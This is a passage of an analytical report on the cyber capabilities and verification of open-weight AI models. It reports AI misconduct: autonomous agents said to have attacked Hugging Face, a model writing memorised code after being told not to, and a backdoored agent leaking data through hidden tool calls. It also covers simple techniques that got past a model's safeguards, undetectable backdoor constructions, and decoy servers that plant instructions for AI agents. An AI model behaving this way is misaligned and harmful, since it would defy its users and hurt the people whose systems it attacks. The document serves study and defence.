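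For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The true lag may be slightly shorter than its latest figures, because AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability. AISI declined to extend the result to other fields or to predict whether open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a flawed version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model must write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to attack. GLM-5.2 reached 21 per cent of the possible milestones and Mythos Preview 57 per cent.

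CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models for these comparisons to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the filters on. The lag is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have before an ability becomes available without restrictions. It doesn't measure how closed and open models compare for someone the closed service would block. The most capable model that person can use may already be an open one.

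It may also be the cheapest. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model. The same attempt would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how testers phrased the request. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious questions that CAISI asked about cyberattacks, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. SaferAI's evaluation had recorded no refusals in cybersecurity or biology. CAISI found that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. A developer could accurately report that the model refused most of the openly malicious questions and still give a misleading picture of its safety. CAISI tested only what prompts could achieve and did not test a version of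 the model with the refusals removed.

### One success in ten

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and published their results on 23 July, so outsiders could read an independent assessment before they could download the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

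On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, and a completed attack matters more to an attacker than the average.

Ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. If the rate were 10 per cent, an attacker who started 22 runs would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At GLM-5.2's price per run, the 22 runs would cost about 1,000 dollars. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network the failed runs might alert somebody. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access.

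### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and warned that it was good enough at attacking software to justify holding back the weights for two weeks. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

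Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. After the two weeks, Z.ai published the 320-billion-weight model under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Users could then run it without the screening and monitoring.

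The eWeek article *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results, which were uneven. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8. GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0. In another exploit test, which had a six-hour limit, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

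The ExploitBench scores show how quickly open models improved over the summer.

| Model | Announced or released (2026) | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 7 April | 57% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 21% to 24% | CAISI, alone and with UK AISI |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 54% | Z.ai |

The last score comes from the developer, whose set-up may have differed from CAISI's, but independent results point the same way. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If Z.ai had promised that the release would add nothing to what people could already download,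 CAISI's finding would have refuted that promise.

The security company Irregular tested the published file on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

In another test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, because a model that has memorised the original can spot what has changed. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. When the researchers forbade the model to write out memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway. A high score on known flaws, such as Z.ai's on CyberGym, might therefore overstate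 how well the model would find new flaws in unfamiliar software.

### Anthropic's test of a competitor

The most alarming assessment came from Anthropic on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, had been the first model to do this with sophisticated exploits. In July, AISI had left open whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

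Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increases what attackers can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Its staff also chose both the tests and the attacks on the safeguards. These are reasons to be careful with the comparison of safeguards, which favors Anthropic's product. The finding about capability is easier to accept, because CAISI, Irregular and Japan's institute all found the model unusually capable, and Z.ai had said much the same. The bypass rate matters less than it seems, because better refusals would mainly have hindered unskilled users and people using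 a hosted copy.

### A month without a known disaster

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects AI* and has defended open models, looked at outcomes instead of scores. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, published in early October, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos Preview. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, cyberattacks would have become more frequent but not a different kind of danger. He said those who warned about open weights had made a prediction that events could prove false, and he expected them to be wrong.

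Within weeks, a run of serious security news became known as "Black October". Researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and in the coding platform GitLab, and hackers apparently stole billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his argument, but admitted "I'm nervous about it" and regretted not having defined what he meant by "fine". He still thought that an attack required several things to go right. For example, the research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to lure people there. This is a fair point about a single exploit, but it is less reassuring given Irregular's tests, in which the model carried out several dependent stages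 on its own.

The autumn's events don't settle the question. By 30 November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, had added breaches at the password manager 1Password and several other companies to their list, and put Binance's loss at $6.34 billion. The list doesn't name the model, if any, behind each attack.

### What an absence of incidents can prove

Suppose that attacks which depend on a released model happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a month. Let $d$ be the share of them that investigators have discovered, made public and traced to the model by the time we look. The chance of knowing about none after $t$ months is $e^{-\lambda d t}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

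$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{d\,t}$$

This is the same rule as for 10,000 clean tests, except that investigators miss most of the failures. If they eventually trace a fraction $a$ of attacks, after a random delay averaging $\tau$ months (with an exponential distribution), then

$$d = a\left[1 - \frac{\tau}{t}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)\right]$$

Nobody knows the real values. The last column of the table assumes that investigators trace one attack in ten, after six months on average.

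| Months with no known attack | Highest plausible rate if investigators trace every attack at once | Highest plausible rate if they trace a tenth, after six months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a month | 380 a month |
| 3 | 1 a month | 47 a month |
| 12 | 0.25 a month | 4.4 a month |

A lack of reported attacks one month after a model's release rules out very little, because most of what happened in that month would still be unknown even if investigators were much better at tracing attacks than they are.

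There are good reasons to think $d$ is small for open-weight models. A victim who finds malicious code on a server usually can't tell which model helped write it. Companies often discover intrusions months later and may not publish what they learn. A government that finds a valuable flaw may keep it secret for years. When attackers run a model on their own machines, no provider has a record of the requests. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worries particularly about attackers finding unknown flaws "in the shadows" and developing reliable exploits for them.

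The lack of logs also biases any comparison between open and closed models. The provider of a closed model can trace misuse and publish a report, but no company can do this for every copy of GLM-5.3. If criminals used both kinds of model equally, the public record would still contain more attacks involving closed models, and open models would look safer than they are.

Lambert's evidence is stronger against the most dramatic predictions. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down power or payments across a country, everyone would have noticed, even if nobody identified the model, so $d$ is close to 1 for harms like this. A quiet first month therefore counts against the idea that any model this capable causes immediate, widespread collapse. But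 the warnings Lambert quotes didn't say how soon the disaster would come, so they were harder to test than he suggested.

A few months without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about the risk of rare ones. Suppose that releasing a model causes an average of one catastrophe every ten years. The chance of seeing none in the first three months is $e^{-0.025}$, or 97.5 per cent. If the release created no risk at all, the chance would be 100 per cent, so three months without a catastrophe hardly help to distinguish the two cases. Observers would need 30 years without one to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most one every ten years, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout. By then, both the model and the software it could be used to attack would be long out of date.

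### What defenders have gained

eWeek reports that Z.ai opened a public ledger with its announcement of GLM-5.3, listing 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, had helped defenders find more than 10,000, as Fasano and colleagues note. The totals say little about which model helped more, since the teams examined different software and may have counted different things as flaws. A flaw also remains useful to attackers until somebody has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

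Z.ai's ledger appeared two weeks before the model's weights. The ledger is good evidence that the model can help defenders, but it doesn't show that defenders needed the weights. Glasswing's results also came from a closed model.

A better case for open weights comes from Hugging Face, the website where many people download them. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that autonomous OpenAI agents attacked the company in July, and that it used GLM-5.2 to contain them. The essay *when guardrails go wrong* calls this a clear example of how open models help cyber defence. Organisations can run such a model without sending sensitive data to another company, and the provider can't withdraw it during an emergency. These are real advantages, but this was one incident, and it doesn't show how well Hugging Face would have managed with a different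 tool.

Defenders are also more likely than attackers to publicise their successes, so the public record would show mostly benefits even if a release helped both sides equally. This makes it hard to test the views of Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that measured the cyber abilities of its models. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, he discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders and how states could turn open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons. Both could be true, because states would prepare such weapons in secret even as software companies fixed their flaws in public.

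### Collecting better evidence

The most useful missing number is how many attacks investigators have examined closely enough to tell whether a particular model was involved. Suppose they examined 200 randomly chosen serious intrusions and found no sign of GLM-5.3. If they could always recognise the model's involvement, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it played a part in at most about 1.5 per cent of serious intrusions. If they recognised it only one time in five, that limit would rise to about 7.5 per cent. They could measure how often they recognise it by staging some intrusions with the model and mixing them into the caseload.

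Incident reports should therefore record which AI tools the attacker used, how the investigator knows, and when the evidence was insufficient to tell. At present, if a report doesn't mention a model, it could be because the attacker used no AI or because nobody checked. Police who seize an attacker's computer can search it for model files and saved prompts, which are much better evidence than the style of the code.

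Companies that host open-weight models can provide part of the missing usage record. A model with 320 billion weights needs expensive hardware, so many users will rent access to it. Hosts could report how many accounts they closed for attempted attacks on each model's service or with its help, without publishing anyone's prompts. The most informative figures might come from companies that sell access to models with the refusals removed. The podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), by Lambert and Florian Brand, links to two such companies. But some hosts promise to keep no customer data, and well-funded attackers can buy their own hardware, so these figures would undercount the users who matter most.

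Decoy servers could help researchers detect attacks that leave no record elsewhere. Researchers could plant instructions on them that a human intruder would ignore and an AI agent might follow. This would show how often agents attack, though it probably wouldn't identify the model. Comparing the number of attacks before and after a release is less promising, because closed models improve at the same time and new open models arrive quickly. For example, Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, only about ten weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

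People who make predictions about a release should also write them down beforehand in checkable form. A critic might predict that within a year there will be at least five attacks on hospitals or utilities in which investigators find the model on the attacker's machines, while a defender might predict none. They would need to agree on who judges the outcome, and on how many such attacks investigators would probably miss, before either could claim much from the result.

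## What open release lets outsiders check

Anyone can examine a released model, although nobody can see everything people do with it. Outsiders can therefore check some promises by open developers that a closed developer's customers would have to take on trust. Most of these promises concern the model file and how it was made, so checking them reveals little about whether someone will use the model to cause harm.

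### Knowing which file you have

A cryptographic hash can tie a test result to one exact file, just as it does for a formal certificate. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character string for a file of any size, and changing a single weight gives a completely different string. A dishonest developer might want two files with the same hash, a harmless one for testers and a dangerous one for the public. Finding such a pair would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, or more than ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

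The hash should cover more than the weights, because developers also ship configuration files and other metadata (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024, *Building Trust*). Such details can greatly affect test results. Qi and colleagues, for example, got much higher biology scores from the first TAR model partly by putting the questions in Llama's usual chat format.

Someone who breaks into a website and replaces a model can also replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures address this problem because the developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone who already has the matching public key can check the signature. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that software companies quickly adopted signing tools after the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a network software company. But a signature can't reveal tampering that happened before signing. The SolarWinds intruders altered an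 update before the company signed it, so customers received malicious software with a valid signature.

A hash can't show what was changed in a modified copy, because it changes just as completely when someone corrects a typo in the metadata as when someone removes the model's refusals. If the change is mechanical, such as rounding the weights, the publisher of the copy can name the original file and the conversion program, and others can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. A match shows where the copy came from, but someone still has to repeat the safety tests on it.

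### Running without a connection

A file of weights is a list of numbers and can't send data anywhere. Some older formats could also carry code that ran when a user opened the file, but the safetensors format, which Hugging Face uses, avoids this. If the user runs the model on a disconnected machine, no prompt can leave it, whatever the developer did in training. Customers of a closed provider can't check whether it keeps their prompts, even if it promises not to.

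This guarantee depends on the model having no internet connection, not on its good behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent, a model that can use software tools, trained to leak data through a hidden tool call when a trigger was present. The user saw the same answer whether or not the agent leaked data. Anyone who gives a local model internet access therefore has to control its outgoing traffic.

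A local copy also stays the same until its owner changes it, so a hospital that has tested a model can keep using that exact version for years. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists protection from unexpected updates among the safety benefits of openness.

### Repeating the tests

Outsiders with the weights can rerun a published evaluation, try other questions and take measurements that a closed service may not allow. François and colleagues give the example of average precision, which measures how well a filter ranks harmful text above harmless text. Computing it requires probability scores, which some closed services don't provide.

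Two runs with the same model file and settings may give different answers. Computers round sums, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the order can vary with the software and with how many requests the computer handles at once, and that one changed token can alter everything after it. A fair replication should therefore aim for similar scores over several runs, not identical text.

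Outsiders who have a model's weights can run their own tests, but they can't confirm the developer's result if the scores or test questions are withheld. Thinking Machines gave no scores for its fine-tuned versions of Inkling, so outsiders have no figures to reproduce. Testers also have good reason to keep some questions about weapons secret.

### What the training data contained

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for its OLMo language models. Anyone can search the data for a virus, a private address or the questions in a safety test. They could also count how often the data matches the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist. If a developer releases only a model's weights, outsiders can look for passages the model has memorised, but failing to find a passage doesn't show that it was missing from the training data.

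A developer could still leave something off the published list. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a company that first trains on private data and then continues on the approved data. It describes a way to catch this, known as proof of learning. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier then:

1. uses a statistical test to check that the first checkpoint consists of random numbers
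2. picks some stretches of training
3. repeats each one from its starting checkpoint with the listed data
4. rejects the record if the result differs too much from the next checkpoint.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes combining the hashes of all the training records into a single signed hash, so that the developer can't change the records later. The verifier must still allow for small rounding differences, which leaves some room for cheating.

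Repeating a few stretches of training is likely to expose large falsifications but can easily miss small ones. If a verifier repeats 50 of 1,000 stretches and the developer falsified 100, the chance of catching at least one is over 99 per cent. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 5 per cent. One stretch could be enough to restore filtered knowledge, since the specialist papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to do this came to 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the model's original training data. With a fully open model, volunteers could divide the work and eventually repeat every stretch.

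Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, add two checks. First, the developer commits in advance to the seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. Second, the verifier looks for the unusually good predictions a model temporarily makes on a passage after training on it, which helps to show whether a particular document was included. These checks caught every attack on proof of learning known at the time. But *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) observes that a closed developer probably wouldn't let a verifier repeat its training, because that would mean handing over the data and weights.

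### Proving a computation without showing it

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way around this by letting a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash but also lets the developer prove facts about the hidden numbers later. It then writes the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers and proves that they hold. It uses lookup tables for functions that are awkward to write this way.

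Much of the work in a language model consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets someone verify a sum without adding it up. Take the function

$$f(x,y) = 2x + 3y + xy$$

and suppose that the developer claims its values add up to 11 when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The developer adds up the two values of $y$ and sends the result as a formula in $x$, which is $5x+3$. The verifier checks that it gives 3 and 8, which make 11, and picks a random value for $x$, say 7. The formula now gives 38. The developer sends $f(7,y) = 10y+14$, and the verifier checks that it gives 14 and 24, which make 38. Finally, the verifier picks a random $y$, say 5, and confirms that $f(7,5)$ is 64.

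A developer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false claim goes undetected in that round only if the verifier picks the crossing point by chance from an enormous range of numbers. A sum with a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the last step relies on the commitment to the weights, and random masks hide numbers that the proof would otherwise reveal.

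### What the proofs cost

Checking these proofs takes little computation, but producing them takes a lot. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists how much computation many systems need, including zkLLM, which proves that a model's calculations on a text were done correctly, and VeriLoRA, which does the same for a step of a kind of fine-tuning that needs little computation. Solberg's Sable came out in November 2026, as did FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces as a way to prove which model produced a response.

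| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass through a text | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Sable | A whole reply | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | By default, one token of a reply | 400.7 billion, using 16.15 billion per token | 71 to 93 times normal processing time |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
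| zkLLMPoT | A score on an auditor's data | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations, on 512 tokens |

Song (2026) reports the FlashProve overhead in *FlashProve-Next*. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable. At Sable's price, proving 10,000 test responses of 4,096 tokens each, including the prompt, would cost about $640 and take one graphics chip 11 days.

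Proving a whole training run is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes per training step on VGG-11, a small image network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The paper's own method instead proves a result about the finished model. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how the model handles harmful requests, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test data only after that, so the developer can't train the model to pass that particular test.

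Open developers get this last benefit without cryptography. They couldn't have trained the released file to pass a test written after the weights became public. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run the test directly, which is 41 to 50 times faster than proving the same result with Sable.

Proofs are more useful when a company hosts an open-weight model for others. Customers may suspect that the company has substituted a smaller model or rounded the weights to save money. Sable's commitment is a fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the public file. Checking a proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, but that doesn't matter when the weights are already public.

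Sable and FlashProve avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token as most likely as the original does at 86.3 per cent of positions. A proof about the whole-number version therefore doesn't establish what the original would have written, and safety tests of the original don't automatically apply to the whole-number version.

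Methods that need less computing power check only part of the model's computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run that proved a sample of layers in Llama-2-70B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion weights, while a sampled check took a few milliseconds but gave a weaker guarantee. Song's method works with the model as companies run it, but at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

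### Audits inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area with encrypted memory, then sign a statement of exactly which program ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this for safety tests. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test, and neither can see the other's material. The hardware then signs the result for a public register. A prototype ran standard tests on Llama-3.1 models.

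This method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song lists the manufacturer's secret keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to eavesdropping as possible weak points. An open model has no weights to hide, but the method could still protect secret test questions. An institute could publish a score on dangerous biology questions, tied to the file's hash, and readers could confirm that the institute hadn't made up the number.

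### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

None of these checks rules out a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor, then sell applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

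Their first construction works for any classifier. The attacker adds a routine that checks the input for a hidden digital signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Nobody without the secret key can forge the signature, so no efficient test that only sends inputs and reads outputs can distinguish the altered model from the original. ("Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size.) The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Someone with the weights might spot the signature routine, since this construction doesn't disguise it, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

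The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, and detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

| Work | Which models | What the tester can have | Assumption |
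|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Random Fourier feature networks | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Random one-layer ReLU networks | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA, a pattern-finding problem, is hard |
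| Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) | Any network that the developer also obfuscates | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) | Many deep feedforward networks | Weights and unlimited computing power | Standard cryptographic ones, needed only to stop others using the backdoor |

In the second construction from the 2022 result, the attacker runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a perfect proof of training, showing that the attacker used the agreed procedure and data, would therefore not reveal the backdoor. To prevent this tampering, the verifier could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together so that none controls the result. An open developer could easily do this by taking its seed from a public lottery held after it publishes its code and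 data.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends earlier work on hiding backdoors from people who have the weights. Its method works with any training method and, with an extra assumption, for language models. It requires even an honest developer to scramble the finished network so that nobody can understand how it works. A company protecting trade secrets might want to do this, but an open developer can publish the network unscrambled, and the construction then does not apply.

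*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a network with a backdoor can be so statistically similar to an unaltered one that even unlimited computing power wouldn't reliably distinguish them. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. The result covers feedforward networks, which are simpler than the transformers behind today's language models, so it doesn't show that someone could use this method to hide a command to leak data in a chatbot.

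Defenders have a better chance against attackers who can only add bad examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if training can teach a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many such examples can use the same training to learn the trigger. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could recover the trigger when it was easy enough for the model to learn, and the attack failed when the trigger was too hard for the defender to learn. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which might be available only after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover a dishonest developer, who can tamper with the weights or the random numbers directly.

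In practice, scanners find many backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed harmful output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. A clean scan is some evidence of safety, but the scanner missed about one backdoored model in eight, and an attacker who can test against the scanner will keep changing the backdoor until the model passes.

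A user may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a few secret inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user can pick a random number $u$, ask for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then ask for the sum of the two answers. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, because the attacker can't predict which sums the user will ask for. The proofs cover only tasks with a suitable mathematical structure, such as those close to linear functions. Nobody knows how to break a request for medical advice into random questions whose answers combine in the same way.

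### What a closed developer's auditors can see

A closed developer decides who may examine its model, for how long and how closely. Auditors who can only send prompts are like the tester in the table's first row, who can't detect even the undisguised signature routine. Auditors who are given the weights can run most of the tests that outsiders can run on an open model, but other researchers can't repeat their work. By contrast, Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. Those researchers didn't need DeepSeek's permission, and others could check their findings using the same weights.

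With a closed company's cooperation, auditors can also learn things that the weights don't reveal, by searching the training data, comparing early versions of the model and asking the staff about decisions. A fully open project publishes much of this, but a developer that releases only weights may disclose no more about its training than a closed one. Auditors of a hosted service can also read its usage logs to find out how often people attempt something dangerous and whether the model helps them. No developer has such logs for private copies of an open model.

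## Safety cases and what the law asks developers to show

A matching hash, a clean backdoor scan and a low score after fine-tuning each support a small claim about a model. Before publishing the weights, someone has to work out what these findings support together. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

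A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a reactor will stay cool if it loses outside power. Its writers divide this into sub-claims that together make the top claim true, for instance that the backup generators will start and that a flood can't disable them all at once. Under each sub-claim they give the evidence, explain why it supports the sub-claim, and record what they still doubt. A reviewer can then challenge one step at a time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other fields, including carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building, have since adopted them.

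Having a safety case doesn't make a system safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, proposed turning safety cases into "risk cases", so that reviewers would focus on how a system could fail. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a document that only confirms what its writers had already decided.

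They also complain that most safety cases for AI start from a finished model and rely on testers not finding a problem. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. For an open-weight model, the clearest such decision is to leave dangerous texts out of the training data.

### Which arguments survive publication

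Existing demands for evidence of safety, including SB 1047's "positive safety determination", were vague, so Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) tried to work out in *Safety Cases* what that evidence should look like. They describe four kinds of safety argument and compare them to reasons for thinking a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | Claim about the AI system | The robber | Once the weights are public |
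|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It is too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting | Is an infant | Available, but has to cover modified copies |
| Control | Restrictions stop it from causing the harm | Is in jail | Lost, because users can remove the restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause the harm but reliably behaves well | Does not steal | Lost, because users can retrain the behaviour |
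| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | Cannot reach the diamond, according to the head of security | Available only if the adviser is vouching for inability |

Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite for control and trustworthiness arguments. They define inability with open release in mind, since their red team must consider what people could do with a system that was "unrestricted (e.g. open sourced)". The red team lists ways to cause the harm and designs harmless proxy tasks that a model would have to manage first. The developer then must show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, and that the fine-tuning was good enough to reveal its real ability. The developer must also argue that the model will keep failing as people modify it, and that attackers won't think of much that the red team missed.

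Those last two steps are much harder with public weights. An open developer can't withdraw the model if a new technique makes it dangerous, so it has to rely on forecasts and a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues cite GPT-2 as a model so weak that a catastrophe is unlikely, though even there they find it hard to rule out later improvements. They compare such a model to an infant who can't steal a diamond, but publishing the weights lets anyone work on making the model more capable.

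They rate inability arguments as strong and already practical, but poorly suited to more powerful AI, because a system that could do half of all intellectual work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects inability to stop being the main argument as models improve, and warns that the alternatives lack well-established methods. If a hosted model becomes too capable for an inability argument, its developer can at least try to build a control argument. Open developers don't have that option, so they get closer to losing their only good argument as their models improve.

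### A safety case for an invented model

Suppose a small company has trained a language model called Heron. (Heron and its figures are invented.) It has 30 billion weights, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per weight per token. The company filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data and now wants to publish the weights.

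METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, suggests starting with cheap preliminary tests. Heron does well enough on these to deserve a closer look, so the company writes a safety case with this top claim:

> For 18 months after release, Heron's weights will not enable any group with less than $500,000 to carry out a biological attack that kills more than 50 people, unless the group could already have done so with what was available on the release date.

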